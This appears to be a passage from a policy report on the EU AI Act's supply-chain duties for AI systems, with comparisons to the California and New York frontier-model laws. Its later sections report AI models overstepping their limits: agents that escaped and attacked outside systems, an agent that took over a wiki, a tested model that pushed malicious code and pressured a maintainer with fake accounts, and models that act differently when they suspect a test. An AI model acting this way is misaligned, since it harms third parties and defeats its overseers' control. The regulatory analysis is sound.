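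The Act treats an AI system separately from the general-purpose model inside it. The system is the finished tool, including its instructions, data connections and user interface, such as the screen where a loan officer reads the result. The provider of a system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. In most supply chains, this is the integrator. The deployer is usually the customer firm, because it uses the system under its own authority in professional work. A bank that builds its own loan tool on a rented model is both the provider and the deployer.

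### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, such as a surgical robot, or it can have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes credit scoring that can deny someone a loan and software that sorts CVs as examples of Annex III purposes.

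The credit entry covers only individuals and excludes fraud detection. The same assistant is therefore high-risk when it screens a family's loan application but not a company's. The consumer chat app in the running example normally falls outside both categories. Its maker has lighter duties, such as making sure users know they are dealing with a machine.

A provider can also conclude that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. This option isn't available for systems that profile people, as tools for judging borrowers almost always do. Schnurr points out that a national authority can disagree with the provider's conclusion and require corrections, so the provider depends heavily on how well it documented its reasoning.

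In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications and took comments until 23 June. Skadden expects the guidelines to influence how authorities interpret and enforce the Act, although they aren't strictly binding (*AI Act Update*, 2026).

### What each role must do

The provider does most of the work required before a system is sold. It runs a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use, checks the quality of the data it used, and writes technical documentation. It also writes instructions that give the system's accuracy, and designs the system so that a person can oversee it. It then carries out the conformity assessment, which involves no outside body for credit scoring and hiring tools. An authority may therefore see the results only after something has gone wrong.

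| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Tests the system, documents it and completes the conformity assessment | Assesses the effect on fundamental rights, if it is a public body or uses the system to score credit |
| During use | Collects and analyses data on performance (post-market monitoring) | Follows the instructions, assigns competent people to oversee the system, monitors it and keeps its logs |
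| After a fault | Corrects, disables or withdraws the system, and reports serious incidents | Informs the provider and the authority of a risk, and suspends use |

The deployer's monitoring duty adds little for a bank, because the Act deems the duty met if the bank follows the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes. The provider's duty is new, because none of the banking rules requires an integrator to keep checking how its product performs for customers.

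The rights assessment is also new for banks. Before using a credit-scoring system, a bank must describe how it will use the system, whom the system could harm and what the bank will do if harm occurs. The draft questionnaire appeared on 16 November, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to send the results to their authority and update the assessment when the facts change. A change to the model could therefore require a bank to update its assessment, if the bank knows about the change.

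The reporting duty covers only serious incidents, which are those that lead to death; serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A system that wrongly rejects borrowers of one ethnic group more often than others could meet the last test, but random errors probably wouldn't, however many borrowers were wrongly rejected.

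### When the duties start

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

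One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A system that meets an officially published standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement in the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality. Without the others, an integrator has to decide how accurate a loan assistant must be and defend that decision later.

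An assistant that an integrator puts on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if somebody significantly changes its design after that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls such a change a substantial modification, and notes a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities use.

This gives integrators a reason to sell early and then leave the design unchanged. Those that rent a model may not be able to keep it unchanged for long, because developers and hosts eventually retire old versions, and moving to a new model may end the exemption. An integrator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could keep both the model and the exemption for years, even if better models have become available.

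### Which authority supervises which system

A bank's financial supervisor will usually enforce the Act for the bank's lending tools. The rule, given on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, covers high-risk systems that a financial institution sells or uses in direct connection with its financial services. A country can choose another authority if it arranges coordination. The rule doesn't cover a bank's hiring software, because recruiting staff isn't a financial service.

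A recital, an explanatory paragraph before the Act's articles, lets these supervisors include the new checks in their existing supervision, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows. That would suit banks, since one examination could cover the model, the outsourcing contract and compliance with the AI Act.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises a system when the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. National authorities don't bring their own cases against the providers of such systems, but they must help the AI Office when it needs them, for example with an inspection in their country. The Commission's *Article 75* page lists exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems that financial institutions provide in connection with their services.

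The AI Office has authority over a system's users only if they belong to the provider's group. A frontier developer that sold a loan tool to banks would therefore answer to the AI Office, and each bank would answer to its financial supervisor. The table gives the likely result in typical cases.

| System | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Loan tool that a bank builds on a rented model | Bank's financial supervisor | The same |
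| Loan tool that a bank buys from an integrator | Probably the bank's financial supervisor | Bank's financial supervisor |
| Loan tool that a model developer sells to a bank | AI Office | Bank's financial supervisor |
| Hiring tool that an integrator sells to a retailer | National market surveillance authority | The same |
| Hiring tool that a model developer sells to a retailer | AI Office | National market surveillance authority |

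The second row is uncertain because the integrator isn't a financial institution. But Article 74 assigns the supervisor based on who uses the system as well as who sells it, so the supervisor can argue that its powers cover the whole system. If that is right, the supervisor could demand the integrator's documentation and its training and testing data, without the integrator having to be designated the way critical suppliers are.

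The split could slow an investigation. If a national authority suspects that a developer's own hiring tool breaks the law, it can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The developer could easily have replaced the model by then.

### How a company becomes the provider

A company can take on the provider's duties without having built the system. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, lists three ways this can happen.

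The simplest way for a company to become a provider is to put its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A large bank that resold the integrator's loan assistant to smaller lenders under its own brand would become the provider, though its contract with the integrator can still allocate the work differently.

A company also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that stays high-risk, or if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The rule on changes of purpose covers general-purpose tools and applies even if nobody alters any code. For example, a company that builds a CV-ranking service on a general chatbot has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so the company is the provider of the resulting system.

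In each case, the first provider stops being the provider of that particular system. Article 25 still requires it to cooperate, because the new provider would otherwise have to certify a system whose inner workings only the first provider understands. The 2026 amendment specifies that this cooperation includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider targeted technical access for testing.

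The disclosure of failure modes is probably the most useful of these for an integrator. Developers learn about their models' faults from tests and from many customers, while an integrator sees only the faults that appear in its own use. But the duty doesn't override trade secrets, and the Act doesn't specify how much a developer may withhold to protect them.

### The opt-out and the written agreement

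Article 25(2) exempts the first provider from the duty to cooperate if it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A developer might therefore try to avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms of use. Schnurr notes that the Act leaves open, among other things, where such a restriction has to appear and whether the developer must back it up with technical safeguards. If a sentence is enough, a developer could keep earning money from customers who ignore the restriction while refusing to help them comply with the Act. A developer that knows about such customers and does nothing should have a weak claim to the exemption, but this isn't stated in the text.

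Paragraph 4 places a separate duty on companies that supply parts of a high-risk system. The provider and each supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The amended paragraph lists AI models among the things supplied, so it covers a developer that sells an integrator access to a model. It probably covers a host too, since it also lists services.

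Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from the agreement requirement unless the component is a general-purpose model. A developer that publishes such a model's weights for anyone to download therefore owes an agreement to any company that builds the model into a high-risk system, though it may never learn that most of these companies exist. The AI Office can publish voluntary standard terms, which would help because the developer could attach them to the download.

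Schnurr considers it unclear whether paragraph 4 requires a developer that has ruled out high-risk use to assist a provider that builds its system into a high-risk one. The wording favours the provider, since the legislature included an opt-out in paragraph 2 but not in paragraph 4. A developer would reply that it makes no sense to require its help with a use it has forbidden.

It is also unclear whether a supplier must announce changes. According to Schnurr, the Act contains few rules on how companies in the chain should notify each other. It doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and a developer with many API customers may be unable to see what they have built. But an integrator can't judge whether its system still complies if it doesn't know the model has changed. Notice of updates therefore seems to count as "necessary information" under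 paragraph 4, and an integrator has good grounds to insist on it in the agreement.

### When an update creates a new system

A change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen in the first conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The law then treats the result as a new system, which needs a new assessment. Schnurr infers from the Commission's general guide to product rules that the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on parts the change doesn't affect.

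In the first of several invented cases in Schnurr's paper, a retailer buys a system that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the vendor's assessment anticipated none of this, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

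Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, or periodically retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for different demographic groups. It might also use the vendor's settings screen to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which involves no new code or data but changes who gets interviews. The paper doesn't classify these changes, because the answer depends on the first assessment and on guidance the Commission has yet to give.

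A vendor that swaps the underlying model, as in the variant that resembles the bank case, is already the provider and keeps the same duties, but it may have to repeat the assessment. The Act exempts changes that the provider foresaw in the first assessment, and it allows the provider of a system that keeps learning to define future changes in advance. A vendor can therefore plan for model swaps from the start.

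Such a plan protects applicants only if it limits the effects of replacing the model. Aclause such as "We may replace the model" covers the replacement but not its effects on the people the system assesses. A better plan would list the tests a new model must pass, including separate results for different groups, and would treat switching to a model that fails them as a change outside the plan.

The hospital case shows that a well-planned update can still cause problems in other systems. A hospital connects four systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it suggests anaesthetic doses, and System C, which monitors patients on the ward, uses it to set how sensitive its alarms are. System D allocates beds based partly on C's output.

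The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor announced this kind of update in its change plan, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But suppose a patient whom the old version rated high-risk now gets a medium rating. System C hasn't changed, but it loosens that patient's alarm settings, which its vendor tested against the old ratings. As a result, C may miss a patient who is getting worse.

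Each vendor can show that its own system complies, but it isn't clear that anyone is the provider of the combination. The Act requires post-market monitoring to cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant, which gives C's vendor some responsibility. But C's vendor can act on it only if it learns about A's update, and the hospital is the only party that deals with both companies. A careful hospital would test the whole chain after every update to any part.

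### High-risk purposes that nobody chose

Schnurr also describes a company that licenses a chat-style system through an API, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. This company is clearly the provider of a high-risk system, because it built the tool to rank applicants.

The outcome is much less clear if the company buys the same system as a general assistant for all its staff. People in HR still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. University teachers might similarly use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade students by hand against those solutions.

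A strict rule would turn thousands of employers and universities into providers, who would need risk management systems and conformity assessments for software they can't inspect. Under a lenient rule, a company could avoid those duties for years while ranking candidates with a chatbot, by calling it a general assistant. The best dividing line is probably how much the decision depends on the output. A hiring decision depends less on a summary that a recruiter reads alongside the CV than on a comparison that determines who gets an interview, even if the same assistant produced both.

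Agents make this harder. Schnurr considers a general-purpose system whose provider adds planning and the ability to use outside tools. Suppose an employer connects the system to its internal systems and asks it to clear a backlog in the recruitment inbox. To do this quickly, the agent ranks the applicants and sends rejections to the bottom half. It has then carried out a high-risk task that nobody deployed it to do.

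Article 25 is a poor fit for this case because it depends on somebody modifying the system's intended purpose. The provider could say that it sold a general assistant, and the employer could say that it asked for a tidy inbox. The employer can prevent this more directly, since it controls whether the agent can read applications and send emails, much as PocketOS and its suppliers could have limited an access token. If the employer discovers the rankings and keeps using them, it has chosen the purpose, and the ordinary rule applies again. The first batch of rejected applicants remains a problem, because the system that rejected them never went through an assessment.

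### CERRE's proposals and the missing guidelines

Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series. CERRE says these members bear no responsibility for the content.

The main proposal is a set of practical criteria for deciding when a change affects compliance, with lists of examples that do and don't. Schnurr suggests following the method of EU guidance on medical-device software, which combines worked examples with a flowchart. Routine updates should generally not count, because companies might otherwise stop improving their systems to avoid a new assessment. The AI Office could consider requiring a periodic review of the combined effect of updates, so that many small ones don't add up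 to a large untested change.

The paper also recommends guidance on agents and on what the first provider has to share. A companion paper covers information sharing, and CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) summarises both. CERRE wants information to pass through direct contracts, because a provider may not be able to identify every company further up the chain. Some of the information would be public, some confidential, and the most sensitive would go only to regulators. As under the outsourcing rules, though, a warning could fail to reach the bank if one company in the chain didn't pass it on.

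A lenient rule on routine updates would suit large technology companies, so readers should take the paper's backers into account. The argument for the rule is still reasonable. If every security fix triggered a new assessment, providers would delay fixes, and paperwork about harmless changes would overwhelm authorities. The proposed periodic review, however, would burden the same companies. For the loan assistant, the review is the more important half of the proposal because small releases can add up to a large change in a model, and adopting the lenient rule without it would leave applicants less protected.

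Both papers were meant to influence guidelines that the Commission has promised. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list, which includes separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published either. Because the dates were postponed, it has a year before the first high-risk duties apply, but integrators are already signing contracts and choosing models for systems they will sell once those duties are in force.

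### Changing the model itself

A company that alters a general-purpose model can also become the provider of a new model. It would then have to provide documentation to authorities and integrators, and might also take on the further duties that apply to the most capable models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't specify how large the alteration must be. The Commission addressed this in its July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces.

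A company that alters a model normally becomes the provider of the altered model if the alteration used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³.

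A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes. By this estimate, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 8 × 10²⁴. Suppose a bank fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) using 100 million tokens of loan files and runs through them three times, for 300 million tokens in all. That takes about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, so the bank would have to do more than 22,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

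The table adds a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and shows what happens when the bank doesn't know the original figure.

| Original model | Threshold (operations) | Bank's fine-tuning (operations) | How many times more the bank would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, figure known | 8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | About 22,000 |
| Large, figure unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | About 9,300 |
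| Small, figure known | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | About 17,000 |
| Small, figure unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | About 2,300 |

Ordinary fine-tuning is far below the threshold in every row. The bank would need more than 6 trillion tokens to reach it with the large model, far more text than any bank has. Software companies that spend heavily on retraining an open-weight model are the most likely to reach it. In both examples, the substitute threshold is lower than the real one, so a developer that keeps its figure secret makes it easier for such a company to become a provider by accident.

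CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that modifies a model enough to become a provider has duties only for the modification. It can meet them, for example, by adding details of the new training data to the original documentation. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page states that they will guide its enforcement, which began on 2 August 2026.

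Computation is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A company can undo much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests with a short fine-tuning run that uses thousands of times less computation than the threshold. The test would therefore be a bad way to decide who has made a model dangerous, though it is defensible for deciding who writes the model's documentation.

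The test for high-risk systems doesn't require a minimum amount of computation. If the bank's fine-tuning changes how the loan assistant treats applicants in a way the integrator didn't foresee in its assessment, the bank may become the provider of the assistant, even though the developer remains the only provider of the model.

### Who answers for the loan assistant

Suppose the bank is in the EU, it is 2028, and the integrator first sold the assistant after the new rules took effect. The integrator is the provider because it sells the system under its own name, and the bank is the deployer. The developer is the provider of the general-purpose model. Under paragraph 4, it is also a supplier that must have a written agreement with the integrator, and the host probably must have one too.

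If the developer announces its update, the integrator has to compare the new version with what its assessment allowed. Suppose the assessment allowed new versions that approved at least 880 of the 1,000 good borrowers in a test file. The new version approves 840, so the integrator should keep the old version or carry out a new assessment before switching. This is the strongest protection the applicants have had under any category so far, because it applies before the update reaches the bank and doesn't depend on the bank's bargaining power.

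If the developer changes the model without announcing it, the integrator has modified nothing, but its system may no longer be as accurate as its instructions state. The integrator remains the provider and must correct the fault once its monitoring finds it. It might argue that the developer made a substantial modification and so became the provider, since Article 25 applies to any third party. Taken literally, this argument would make a developer the provider of every high-risk system built on its model, including many it does not know about. Authorities are unlikely to accept it without guidance.

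If the integrator can't get the documentation it needs about the model, it can complain to the European Commission, which has opened a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. If the bank has reason to think the system threatens people's fundamental rights, it has to suspend the assistant and tell the integrator and its own supervisor. If the wrong rejections are spread evenly across all groups, the bank may not have to report anything.

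The bank must tell applicants that a high-risk system was involved, and they can ask the bank to explain the system's role in the decision. An authority can fine the integrator up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for a company of its size, whichever is higher), but the rejected applicants receive none of that money.

The supervisor can trace the fault further than it could under DORA. It can examine the integrator's test records, and if it can't finish its investigation because it can't get information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for that information. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant, which could include the developer's record of what changed.

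## Duties on the developer of a frontier model

The high-risk rules depend on how people use a model. The AI Act also places duties on the developer that depend on what the model can do, however customers use it. The law estimates this capability roughly from the amount of computation used in training. California and New York have passed similar laws, and in September 2026 several American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. These rules cover the safety of the model itself, which the banking and resilience rules mostly do not.

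### Which models carry a systemic risk

Every company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply if the model has "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale through the supply chain.

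The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

In the earlier fine-tuning example, the larger model exceeds the threshold, and the smaller one used about a fourteenth of the computation needed to reach it. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could therefore come under these duties before it has earned much revenue.

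The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of how dangerous it is, but the developer knows that amount before release, when nobody can list everything customers will do with the model.

### The four duties and the Code of Practice

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines that hold it from theft and attack.

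The article gives little detail on how to do this. Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer that doesn't sign still has to explain its own approach to the AI Office.

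The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. For each risk, they decide in advance how much to accept, then test the model, add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. They describe this procedure in a framework and the results in a model report, and send both to the AI Office.

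The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Commitment 8 of the Code deals with who inside the company must manage these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities: ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight. If a developer is about to release an update, for example, the executive in charge of the product could have ownership, which means managing the risks the release creates. A senior safety executive, who must not also run research or product development, would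 support and monitor that work, including the risk assessment. Internal auditors or an outside firm would provide assurance that the process works, and a board committee would oversee it all. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

This resembles the "effective challenge" that American bank supervisors look for, and it has the same weakness. A safety executive's objection to a release has an effect only if the company listens, and the Code doesn't expressly give that person a veto. But if a dangerous model were released, investigators would at least know whom to ask about the decision.

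### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The law firm WSGR says the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines. A regulation that took effect on 10 August covers how developers must give access for testing and how the Commission runs a case that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

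Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* recounts that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, although it had said it preferred to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

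The requests became more urgent after two incidents that summer. OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to a report carried by Euronext. Their voluntary documents didn't satisfy the AI Office, which sent them formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

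The Act may not cover such incidents. Lawyers quoted in Constantin's article argue that its research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal and never released. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape doesn't fit that definition well. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). On the text alone, the lawyers have the better argument about unreleased models. The Commission has a stronger case when the model is already on sale, or when the incident reveals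 poor security at a company that sells similar models.

Another case shows a gap in the reporting rules. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages to each other. Outside researchers found the messages before anyone with a duty to look for them did. OpenAI filed an incident report, but the Commission wouldn't disclose when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The article notes that the Code's deadlines all depend on a breach or on harm, so no deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without measurable damage.

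A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Recall is its strongest power, and no use of it has been reported. In November, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament were still urging the EU, in an open letter, to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

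The letter also objects that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, which the EU can't yet verify well. Pisonero Hernández reported that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Without that many staff, the AI Office will mostly read test results that the developer chose and produced.

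### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

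| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, with the same two thresholds |
| Main documents | Framework and model reports, sent to the AI Office | Framework and a report on each new model, both public | Public safety framework |
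| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU and American systems overlap enough that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, draws on both the Code and SB 53 in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). But the American penalties are much smaller. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, while the EU's cap is at least fifteen times as high.

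SB 53 is more useful than the EU rules in two respects. Developers must publish the Californian documents, so a bank can read them, whereas the fuller EU reports go to the regulator. SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from this use.

Its definition of a catastrophe is narrow, though. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Incidents that developers must report include harm from such a catastrophe and loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An ordinary wrong answer isn't a reportable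 incident, even if thousands of customers receive it.

Federal action doesn't appear to have displaced either law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress could override both laws, and the 26 attorneys general were still asking it not to in their September 2026 letter.

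The federal government has instead relied on voluntary commitments, set out in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

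An outside auditor could still improve on the state laws, which mostly require a developer to publish its own account of its safety work. How much depends on what the auditor can see and publish, and on what happens after a bad result. Under a voluntary accord, a company that ignores the auditor faces no fine. But if the company had already promised the safeguard in question in its published framework, California could penalise it for breaking that promise.

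### What each party could have detected in July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model went beyond the test and submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that this caused no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the model had internet access and that its cyber safeguards were off, and calls its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

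No bank or cloud host was responsible for this test. But suppose a software company had used the same model, through a cloud host, for a security task on its own machines. If the company kept the relevant logs and somebody read them, it could have seen the agent sending code to a stranger's project and opening accounts. From that one event, it couldn't have told whether the model often behaves this way, and it might have blamed its own instructions.

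If the host stored requests and answers for that model, it could have searched them for malicious code, but legitimate security testers write malicious code too. The host wouldn't know which systems the customer had permission to attack, and the fake accounts would be on another company's website.

The developer had the best chance of finding the problem before anyone used the model. It could have built a fake software project, run the scenario hundreds of times and counted the attacks. The institute did something similar afterwards when it replayed the incident, and found that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce the attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often classified such an attack as harmful. No customer could have learned from a single log that the model could do this and still attack.

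In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could mean that they are safer or that they behave better when they suspect a test. A developer can investigate this by examining a model's internal workings and comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. A customer that rents the model cannot examine its internal workings and can make only part of that comparison.

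A developer may still fail to notice, as OpenAI did with the wiki. The people running the test could have prevented this attack without understanding the model, by blocking the model's internet access.

The reporting rules are poorly suited to this incident. It caused no harm, so it may have no fixed reporting deadline under the Code, unless the attempt counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. It probably isn't reportable under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger, not its developer. Yet other developers and customers could learn more from it than from many incidents that cause damage.

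### Whether duties belong with the developer or downstream

Developers have the access and the specialists to change how a model behaves, and one repair reaches every customer. Suppose 500 integrators each build a safeguard against the same fault and 5% of them get it wrong, leaving 25 unsafe applications. Repairing the model itself would spare all 500 that work, but a faulty repair could make every application unsafe, so integrators still have a reason to run their own tests.

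Whether an action is harmful often depends on context that the developer lacks. For example, security testers are paid to break into computers, which would be a crime without the owner's consent. A loan model that approves 84% of good borrowers might be acceptable as a first filter that loan officers review, but not as a system that makes the final decision. Only the integrator and the customer firm know which of these they have built. They also control the access tokens and can foresee how their own staff will use the tool.

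The cost of these duties might also keep small developers from competing, while a large developer can afford a safety department. That is a good reason to set thresholds, and SB 53's revenue test addresses most of this concern. Cost is a weaker reason to move the work downstream, because many integrators are smaller than the developers that supply them, and each would have to repeat the work with less information.

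The fairest division of duties depends on whether a safety property should hold for every customer. No customer needs a model that deceives strangers, attacks people who have nothing to do with its task or hides its actions from the person in charge. The developer should have to test for these behaviors and fix them. The companies that decide what an agent can access, and how accurate it must be in a particular job, should remain responsible for those choices. Customers who switch off a safeguard, or fine-tune an open model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, should become responsible for what the safeguard would have stopped.

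This division works only if the developer tells integrators what it changed and they report the failures they see. Current law handles the first better than the second. A customer firm that sees an agent do something alarming but harmless usually has no duty under these developer laws to tell the developer.

### The bank's update and the injured user

The developer may have done everything Article 55 requires before releasing the update in the bank case. It could have tested whether the new version helps with weapons, attacks computers, manipulates people or resists control, and found no increase in risk. None of those tests involves a loan application. When the assistant then rejects creditworthy applicants, the fault is probably too small and ordinary to count as a systemic risk, so the developer has no incident to report.

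If 80 banks used the same model and it turned down applicants of one ethnic group more often than others, the harm would affect fundamental rights at scale, and the developer might have to report it within fifteen days. That duty would apply only after the developer learned of the harm, so a bank or an integrator would first have to notice the pattern and tell the developer.

The basic duty on developers of all general-purpose models is more useful here than the heavier duties. The developer must give integrators documentation on what the model can and can't do, and keep it up to date. A signatory to the Code should normally answer an integrator's request for necessary further information within fourteen days, so an integrator that knows about the update can ask what changed. The answer may not help much, because the developer has probably never tested the model on loan files. In California,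 the developer would have to publish a new report if the update substantially modified the model, but the report would cover catastrophic risks and intended uses, not credit decisions.

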